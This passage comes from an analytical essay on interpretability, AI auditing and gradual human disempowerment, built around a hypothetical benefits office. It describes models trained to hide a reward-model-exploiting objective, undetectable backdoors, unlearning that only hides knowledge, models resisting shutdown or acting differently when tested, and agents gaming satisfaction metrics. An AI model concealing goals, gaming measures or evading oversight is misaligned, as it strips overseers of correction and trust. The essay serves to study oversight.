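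The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. It measured progress largely by how closely the autoencoders reproduced the model's original activity, but had no way to tell how accurate they needed to be. The team learned more by testing them on a practical task. For example, it had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but this turned out to be mostly false.

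Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles that better autoencoders wouldn't remove. If researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it is. Models now work through long conversations and use outside tools, which adds many more steps to explain. Some researchers build networks that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough to use for the most advanced models.

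The team still counts several things as successes. Researchers have found that models sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan down, and that they have internal signals for whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers have also learned more about why certain models deceived people or resisted being shut down. Nanda and colleagues are particularly impressed by the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested led to misbehaviour. A method based on comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts worked best there, ahead of the far more elaborate autoencoders.

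They now recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a smaller task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They warn that the smaller task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly thinks about lying could get a perfect score on such a task and still miss strategic deception.

The team sees complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, without claiming it is useless or impossible, and argues that most additional researchers would achieve more on other work. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

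These are good reasons for a research team to spend its time differently, but they don't show that partial understanding is enough for every overseer. Overseers who can't reliably understand a system's inner workings may sensibly turn to other safeguards, such as monitoring, but they should probably also entrust less to the system.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much partial understanding can reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they gave a model a secret aim, then asked other researchers to find it.

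The aim involved reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

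Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internal numbers and training data discovered its hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The teams combined several methods. With an autoencoder, a team could see that features connected with reward models' flaws were active in ordinary conversations, then search the training data and find the invented documents. Since all three successful teams had access to both the network's internals and the training data, we can't tell from the contest how much of their success came from looking inside the network. There were also only four teams, so the fourth may have failed because it was unlucky or less skilled.

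In a non-blind follow-up, the researchers found that they could uncover the model's hidden aim from its behaviour alone. The model had learned to conceal the aim when it spoke as an assistant, but it did so less reliably when they had it write the user's side of the conversation.

Later work gives weaker support for examining a model's inner workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and varied the investigator's tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many different prompts and analysed the answers. Some tools that had worked well in isolation didn't help once the investigator had to decide when to use them and what the results meant.

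A more promising use is to compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added. An office could do the same whenever it has both versions, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw already in the original.

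Their study also gives an example of something that ordinary testing misses. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computers. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to Inc. Russia, they examined 23 such models, which appeared to have practically lost the knowledge when given standard tests. But for most of the questions they used to get right, 14 of the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers could partly restore the knowledge by changing a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000.

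If a benefits office mistakenly trained an agent on leaked medical records, the agent might refuse or fail to repeat anything from them, but someone with the right tools could still extract the records.

We can estimate what an inspection is worth even if it misses things. Suppose the director thinks there is a 5% chance that the wage agent looks for regular amounts. Engineers inspect it with a method that finds such a rule 60% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the rule is there is:

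0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

The inspection has reduced the risk from 5% to about 2%, which more files like the old ones could not have done. But the 60% detection rate is hard to establish, because researchers can measure it only on flaws they have planted themselves, and natural flaws may be harder or easier to find.

Access also affects what an auditor can conclude. An outside auditor who can only exchange messages with a model has the same limited access as the team that failed. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organisations, which may receive saved versions of its models, training data and source code, depending on what they are assessing. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will examine models' internal activity during training. The blogger welcomes the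 agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Whether networks are tidier than they look

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to represent several different things. A well-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

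Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata concludes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. Other neurons that look muddled often started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

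Neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two separately, as "poles". In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles seem to have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

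As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the new figure of 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023, by its most generous measure. That project studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. A better comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. That is still a big improvement on 1.7%.

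Other researchers have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that describing a model's computation with neurons takes no more parts than describing it with autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only at what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron contributed the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

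Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to use. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is useful evidence that a description can work for text outside the collection. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

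They also found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests an engineer could ignore most of the network at any given moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the exercise on 23 open models but found that the result depends on whether you count the share of neurons or their number. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it needs grows about twentyfold, so an engineer still has more to explain in a larger model.

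A 2.9% rise in average error might also hide a large change in a few rare cases, a problem that simplified descriptions have in general.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that neurons may do something different in combination, Hindustan Times reports. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could each be harmless, but contribute to a dangerous plan when both are active.

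A network with 300,000 neurons has about 45 billion possible pairs, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Most pairs never work together in a meaningful way, so researchers don't have to study them all, but they must find the ones that do. Unexplained neurons are also a problem. If researchers can't explain 3% of the network's 600,000 poles (two per neuron), 18,000 remain unexplained, while Shone and Dunlap changed a model's apparent knowledge with a few dozen neurons.

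Cammarata's results make me more hopeful that engineers will be able to explain particular decisions quickly, and perhaps notice a rule like the one about regular amounts. But the results aren't yet enough to promise that a network contains nothing dangerous, because the part left unexplained could be important. A translator who knows 97% of the words in a contract could still take a clause to mean its opposite if "not" is among the words they don't know.

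### Flaws that inspection can't find

Even perfect access to a network may not reveal a backdoor, a deliberately hidden weakness that lets somebody who knows a secret change the system's decisions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain networks in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

They proved two main results. One applies to a tester who can only try inputs and look at the outputs. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor that checks each input for a digital signature, the kind of code that websites use to prove their identity. If the signature is valid, the system gives whatever answer the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so the tester will practically never find one. This works for any model if secure digital signatures exist. But somebody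 who examined the program might notice the signature check.

The other result covers inspectors who can see the training data and everything in the finished network. It applies to a simple type of network that starts with a large set of random numbers and keeps them fixed while a final layer learns from the data. An honest developer draws those numbers from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a faint pattern along one secret direction. The dishonest developer then trains the network in the usual way. Anyone who knows the direction can reverse the network's decision on almost any input by changing the input slightly.

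The proof shows that no efficient method can tell the two networks apart noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the network. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers believe this because solving it would also solve long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

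Neither of these simple types is a modern language model, whose training changes nearly all of its numbers. The proof also concerns a skilled saboteur, and there is no reason to expect an accidental flaw to be so well hidden. But if the assumption is right, the proof does rule out any efficient inspection method that finds every backdoor in every network.

An office can still protect itself without finding the flaw. It could have someone it trusts supply the random numbers, so that the developer can't choose them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their method queries the model on many disguised versions of an input and combines the answers, so that a backdoor affecting the original input has little influence. It works only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical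 pattern, which might be true of calculating a payment but probably not of judging a disability.

### Explaining one agent does not explain the office

Even if engineers had a complete and correct explanation of every model in the benefits office, they could still miss a failure caused by how the agents work together.

For example, one agent won't decide a claim unless the bank statement is less than 30 days old. Another requests a new medical report whenever a claimant adds a document, in case their circumstances have changed. The report takes 35 days to arrive, and by then the bank statement is too old, so the first agent asks for a new one. When the claimant sends it, the second agent requests another medical report, so nobody who needs a medical report ever gets a decision.

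An engineer who looked inside the first agent would find that it compares dates correctly, and the second agent does what its designers wanted. The trouble comes partly from the 35-day wait for doctors' reports, which isn't inside either network. If reports took 20 days, the same two agents would cause no trouble.

Someone could find this problem by following one stuck claim through the office's records, without knowing anything about neurons. This is also mechanistic understanding, but the parts are agents, rules and documents. In the formal terms used earlier, explaining each network gives the lower links in the chain, and the office still has to test the links above them.

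The higher links are often easier to study, because people wrote many of the rules and the agents leave messages that investigators can read. But they can also change faster. An agent's network may stay the same for six months while its memory and the shared files change every hour, so an explanation of how it treated a claim on Monday may no longer apply on Tuesday. In the teams that Shen and colleagues tested, a description of the model's neurons might explain why one agent overlooked an ethical limit, but an overseer would also need to know how the manager agent had divided up the work.

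If complaints begin after the office changes how agents share files, an overseer should usually study the agents' messages first. But if one agent gives strange answers even when engineers test it alone, they have more reason to look inside its network.

### Three questions for the overseer

Before giving agents a new power, an overseer can ask whether any harm would be irreversible, whether the conditions will be new, and whether the system could behave differently when people are watching.

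If the office can undo a mistake, it seldom needs to understand the network beforehand. Suppose the agents choose the order in which staff read files. They might choose badly for a week, but few people will suffer lasting harm if reviewers check the queue and can restore the old order. The overseer needs to be able to detect failures and reverse them.

A system can safely make irreversible decisions without anyone understanding its inner workings if conditions are familiar and it can't tell when it is being watched. For example, a simple program that shreds paper files after scanning them could destroy someone's only copy of a document. But the program can't recognise a test, and the office can try it on thousands of copies of its usual paperwork. A long record of success would be good evidence that the program is safe, until the office starts receiving a different kind of document.

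A system's past record is less relevant under new conditions, so the overseer should widen the tests and use any partial understanding of the system to choose them. Careful tests of the new cases may be enough for an ordinary program. But a language model that can recognise artificial situations might do well in tests and behave differently in use, which gives the overseer a much stronger reason to want evidence from inside it.

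The flood raises all three problems. Families who lose their benefits could lose their homes, the charity's payments are unlike anything in the office's records, and the agents are language models that may detect invented files. Full mechanistic understanding would help, but nobody can provide it. An inspection that found no problems and reduced the risk to 2% would be useful, but 2% is still a lot when 4,000 families could lose their income on the same morning.

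The director can instead refuse to let the agents stop any of these families' benefits. The office's reviewers could read all 4,000 files in eight working days at their usual pace, and the families would keep receiving money in the meantime.

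## Keeping people in charge of AI-run institutions

The director could protect the flooded town's families because the benefits office still followed the director's orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that in the future people could keep such jobs but lose the power that goes with them. They think this could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions, so their argument is a hard test of whether understanding can keep people in charge.

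### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need them. In the United States, pay for work comes to about 60% of national income and consumer spending to about 70%, so most companies depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate people and to avoid angering too many at once.

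Governments need people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that need. Suppose a minister orders a benefits office with 400 human caseworkers to cut off disabled people. Some caseworkers would refuse, others would tell a newspaper, and a strike would stop all payments. If AI agents do the work and 20 people review it, the reviewers can strike and the office will still issue 10,000 decisions a day. The agents' obedience is part of the problem, because officials, police and soldiers who can refuse an order limit what a government can do.

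Competition would push people to hand over this work. A company that insists on human review of every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that relies on human planners may fear falling behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. If parliament rewards the benefits office for cutting costs, AI agents will probably find more ways to cut them than caseworkers would.

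One institution can't easily fix the problems of another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The benefits office would supply most of the country's income, and a minister could punish a troublesome region by changing one rule. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the government's goodwill.

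People might even get richer as this happened. In the milder version, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. In the worse version, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

The most doubtful step is the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which get much of their money from oil or similar sources. These governments can tax their citizens lightly and still have the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But political scientists still dispute how much oil harms democracy, and Norway has stayed democratic through half a century of oil wealth. Pensioners also seem to count against the claim, since they do little paid work, yet politicians court them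 because they vote. A defender could reply that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners live in countries that still need everybody else. Nobody has observed a state that needs hardly anyone, so we can't tell from history how its citizens would fare.

### What each target can do about it

Failure detection may miss people's gradual loss of influence over an institution. Over ten years, the benefits office makes about 25 million decisions, and auditors might find that every one followed the rules. Meanwhile, parliament could change those rules on the advice of AI systems in 300 small steps, each with a sensible purpose, until a family with a disabled child gets half of what it used to. A monitor that looks for wrongful decisions would detect nothing. An overseer could instead count the loss of influence as a failure and monitor for it, but would first need a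 way to measure it.

People may be able to predict that they will lose control of an institution without being able to prevent it. An analyst might correctly forecast that human officials will propose 40% of rule changes next year, 20% the year after and almost none within five years. Factory workers who learn that their employer will automate the plant in two years can use that time to bargain or retrain, but a warning on the last day would be too late to help. Forecasts of disempowerment are therefore most useful early, although that is also when they are hardest to believe.

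Mechanistic understanding of every model wouldn't restore people's bargaining power. A hand-loom weaver in the early nineteenth century could have learned what every gear in a power loom did and still lost the trade to it, because the mill owner no longer needed weavers. Likewise, a complete explanation of the benefits agents wouldn't make the office need caseworkers. It would help against a different danger, that somebody has secretly trained the agents to favour a particular party or company. People would then lose influence to an identifiable group, and evidence from inside the models could expose it.

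Intervention matters most, but the overseer needs the authority to act as well as knowledge, and the consequences of stopping have to be bearable. A minister who knew exactly what was wrong with the AI agents might still leave them running because a shutdown would cause a backlog. The longer the office had relied on AI, the fewer experienced caseworkers it could bring back.

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Paul Christiano imagined an extreme case in which people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to take it back. Most of those acting in the world, counting the AI systems, wouldn't want to reverse the change.

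Less extreme delegation may be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, a benefits office run almost entirely by AI could be safe if parliament could still replace the AI within a month. Having many human managers wouldn't be enough to make an office safe if none of them could change anything.

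### Influence in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can make the idea of influence more exact. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an action as a message and its result as what arrives at the other end. The more reliably somebody could work out the action from the result, the more influence the action had. If A is the action and S is the result that the person later observes, then:

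empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is entropy, the same measure of unpredictability that Conant and Ashby used, and H(S | A) is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, because empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they usually do. If the logarithms are base 2, empowerment is measured in bits.

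Suppose the director can give four instructions: raise benefit rates by 10%, raise them by 5%, leave them alone, or cut them by 5%. Each instruction leads to a different level of monthly spending if the office carries it out. When the director is equally likely to give any of the four, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is zero, so the director has 2 bits of influence over spending. More generally, perfect control over N distinguishable results gives log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains.

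Now suppose engineers have tuned the agents to hold spending at €300 million a month. When the director raises the rates, the agents become stricter about doubtful claims and approve fewer people. When the director cuts the rates, they approve more. Spending is €300 million whatever the director orders, so H(S) is zero and the director has 0 bits of influence over it. An analyst could predict the figure perfectly, and an engineer could explain exactly how the agents keep it steady. Conant and Ashby would count these agents as excellent regulators, since they make the outcome as predictable as possible by cancelling out disturbances, which now include the director's orders.

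A director can lose much of their influence without losing all of it. If the agents follow an instruction 70% of the time and otherwise produce one of the other three results at random, the director has 0.64 bits of influence, less than a third of the original amount.

People can also misjudge how much influence they have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects a person expects. A director who signs an order every week and receives a polite confirmation may believe they have 2 bits of empowerment when they have none. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of chatbot users, concludes that feeling more capable with AI isn't enough to secure meaningful human agency on a large scale or over time.

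Bits are a seriously flawed measure of power because they count trivial choices as much as important ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three moves. One design gives the person a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, and the other lets them achieve whichever goal they choose. The board scores 9 bits and the other design about 3.7, so an assistant built to maximise empowerment would choose the board. In the office, this would be like letting the director choose the wording and layout of every letter but not who gets paid.

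Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to start from the chance that a person would achieve each goal if they tried. They also show how to estimate retained influence from a system's logs, by comparing how often people get the result they want with how often it would have come about anyway. If those rates are p and q, people have at least this many bits:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the director wants each of the four spending levels equally often, so chance alone would produce the right one 25% of the time. If the director gets the desired level 90% of the time, the formula gives at least 1.37 bits. At 25% it gives zero, but at 0% it gives 0.42 bits, because reliably getting the wrong level is also a kind of influence. An office that used this measure would therefore need to report the success rate beside it.

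The logs must also record what the director wanted, which may be hard to establish. If the agents write the director's briefings, the director may start asking only for what the agents recommend. The success rate would then be close to 100% even though the director had stopped deciding anything.

### When understanding gives influence back

Klyubin and colleagues point out that knowing the circumstances can increase a person's empowerment. Suppose the benefits office has equal numbers of quiet and busy weeks. Stricter checks reduce wrongful refusals in a quiet week, but in a busy week they increase them by lengthening the queue until claimants' documents expire. Looser checks have the opposite effects. A director who can't tell the weeks apart has 0 bits of influence over whether wrongful refusals rise or fall, because stricter and looser checks are each equally likely to have either result.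 A director who can tell them apart has 1 bit, even though the office itself works the same way.

Better information about results can also help, because Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that a person can perceive. If the director's reports show the same figure after every order, the director has no empowerment in this sense, even if those orders change thousands of lives.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another case where understanding could help. They imagine an interface that achieves either of two goals 90% of the time, then swap its connections so that trying for one goal leads to the other. In their calculation, the person keeps acting as before and their success rate falls to zero, but someone who discovered the swap could ask for the opposite goal.

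Understanding a system can restore people's influence over it when a control still works but they are misusing it or can't see its effects. If the control no longer does anything, understanding the system only lets them discover that. For example, if a director's agents hold spending at €300 million whatever the director decides, somebody has to change the agents' target, and that takes authority over the engineers.

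Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how a whole society might lose the ability to tell whether it is achieving its goals or only improving the figures. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for goals like actually preventing crime, where somebody has to understand why a policy should help. Christiano predicts that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the figures.

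For a while, people could repair each measure as it failed. Suppose the benefits office rewards its agents for receiving few complaints, and complaints fall because the agents have made the complaint form hard to find. The office switches to counting appeals, and the agents start writing letters that make an appeal sound hopeless. It then surveys claimants, and the agents learn to send the survey on the day claimants get paid. Each repair requires someone who can see how the last measure failed. In Christiano's scenario, the repairs eventually become too complicated for people, so AI systems make them, again by trial and error, with success judged by something easy to measure.

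People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really do get richer for a time, and well-informed observers disagree about whether the world is improving. According to the essay, popular movements for reform are likely, but they probably won't be well directed.

This is the best practical argument for maintaining people's understanding, but much of what they need to understand lies outside the models. An official who visits 50 claimants a year could learn that the surveys arrive on payday without knowing anything about neural networks. Understanding how the models work internally matters more in the second half of the essay, where some AI systems behave well only because doing so wins them influence. Such systems could pass every behavioural test until they no longer needed to, at which point an automated army might ignore a general's order.

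Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. A government could therefore run ten well-studied systems instead of a thousand hurried ones. This would be slower and less convenient, and any flaw the ten shared would do more harm.

People may also stop wanting to understand, as Horvitz and West warned in 2026. This could happen before they lose the ability. A student who expects agents to take over benefits law within five years has little reason to study it now, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and think it could speed up the change people expect. The disinvestment would hardly show up in the usual statistics. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to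 be Cooperative* (2026) notes that measures of what people and AI achieve together can't show how AI is changing what people learn. An office's results could improve every year while its staff became less curious about how it worked.

### Reasons that citizens can follow

Some philosophers argue that governments owe citizens an understanding of public decisions, whether or not it helps them get what they want. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that government by algorithm, or "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions by making them harder for people to take part in or understand. If legitimacy depends on a fair procedure as well as a good result, this objection would stand even if AI agents made better decisions.

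Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who hold power must be able to explain their decisions, and the computer systems behind them, so that reasonably competent members of the community can judge whether they are using that power properly. They owe this explanation to the public as a whole, which goes further than the AI Act's right to reasons for individuals. Telling a claimant "your savings are €400 over the limit" might satisfy the claimant, but the public would also need to know who set the limit, why, and how the agents treat doubtful cases.

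Few citizens understand the tax code, but most people don't think this makes taxation illegitimate. Citizens rely on lawyers, journalists and opposition parties to read it for them, and these readers are independent of the tax office and can follow the text. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will write laws that suit machines, which people could then navigate only with the help of AI. A journalist who needs the government's own model to explain those laws can provide little independent check on the government.

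Explaining a bad rule also doesn't make it acceptable. A government could clearly announce that it will stop paying benefits to anyone who criticises it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) accepts that understanding alone doesn't resolve conflicts of values or make decisions legitimate. Citizens need to be able to act on an explanation, for example by voting out the people who gave it.

### Measuring what people have kept

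Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence much as economists track employment. For the economy, they would count AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and estimate the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. For culture, they would measure the share of the most widely consumed material that people created. For the state, they would examine the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts and policymaking, and whether voting and other democratic methods still change policy.

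The last of these comes closest to measuring influence. Most of the others measure how much people take part, which is easier to fake. A benefits office could have 20 reviewers sign all 10,000 of its daily decisions and report 100% human involvement, even though each reviewer would have less than a minute per decision.

Small trials would give the office better evidence. Each month, it could pick a harmless instruction at random, such as which of four groups of claims to decide first, and check whether it was carried out. It could also record how long a rule change takes to get from an official's proposal to the payments. These trials would reveal agents that cancel out orders, provided the agents didn't treat the trials differently from orders that mattered.

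Kulveit and colleagues also propose that AI systems or their outputs should be understandable enough for people to navigate law, public institutions and science on their own. The benefits office could test this by choosing 50 of its rules at random and asking officials to explain, without AI, what each rule does and whom it affects. If they could explain all 50, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about 6% of the office's rules were too hard for them to explain. If they could not explain 20 of them, the office would have a reason to simplify its rules before adding more.

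Limits on AI are harder to sustain than measurements. Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems, though people would then have to oversee the delegates. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

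### How much of this is likely

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for leaving out conflict. Its author, Petr Jedlička, says they describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that hold it back. In their account, society gives way to technology, but historically people have also organised against technologies, regulated them and changed their purpose. Jedlička borrows a historian's image of technology as opening a door that people must still decide to walk through.

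Expectations can change the outcome too. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A prediction of disempowerment could instead provoke strikes, bans or election results that prevent it. Jedlička doesn't think this makes the future safe, since fear of AI could cause serious upheaval.

This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth, unopposed decline. It is a weaker reason to relax, because resistance works only while people have something to withhold or a vote that counts, and only if they know what to resist. For example, a campaign to require a human signature on every decision could fully succeed without changing anything. If Jedlička is right that people are willing to fight, it becomes more important that they understand which parts of an institution still respond to them.

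Direct evidence is scarce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller, individual form of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used privacy-protecting software to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to express their own values.

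Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, asked the chatbot to write complete romantic messages, including emojis, and to tell them when to send each one. A few later regretted sending what the chatbot had written, and one description of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

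Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The researchers don't know the cause. The data come from conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, so the trend might reflect a change in who sends feedback. They also found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

The study can't show how much harm followed, because the researchers saw only single conversations, not the rest of people's lives, and mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They studied one company's product, and several of them work for that company. They counted the loss of skills only when it affected a person's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values. A person who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still vote and work, so the results provide little evidence about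 whether governments will go on needing citizens.

The approval ratings are the most relevant finding for institutions because they suggest that users sometimes like the conversations that put their judgement most at risk. A company that trained its chatbot to earn approval could therefore increase that risk while its main measure of quality improved. This is a small, real example of the gap Christiano described. A benefits office that judged its agents by claimants' satisfaction could make the same mistake.

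### Which understanding helps against which loss

People can lose influence over an institution in several ways, and each calls for something different from its overseers:

| How people lose influence | Prediction | Failure detection | Intervention | Mechanistic understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution no longer needs their work, taxes or consent | Gives warning, most useful early | Finds no faulty decision | Needs political power, used while people still have it | Does not restore bargaining power |
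| Agents cancel out human orders | Can be perfect and change nothing | Trial orders can reveal it | Somebody must change the agents' target | Can show how the agents do it |
| A measure stops reflecting what people care about | Forecasts of the measure stay accurate | Needs people who know the lives behind the figures | Replace the measure, repeatedly | Helps if a model is exploiting the measure |
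| Stopping the system becomes too costly | Can estimate the cost in advance | Practice shutdowns reveal it | Needs a working fallback | Helps little |
| Rules become too complex to follow | Correct forecasts are no substitute for reasons | Officials fail to explain sample rules | Simplify the rules | Explaining the networks does not explain the rules |
| People lose interest in understanding | Can show falling demand for training | Joint results may hide it | Pay people to learn and practise | Is itself one of the things lost |
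| AI systems seek influence for themselves | Unreliable if they recognise tests | Hard, because they behave well at first | Must come before they can resist | Could help most, but remains incomplete |
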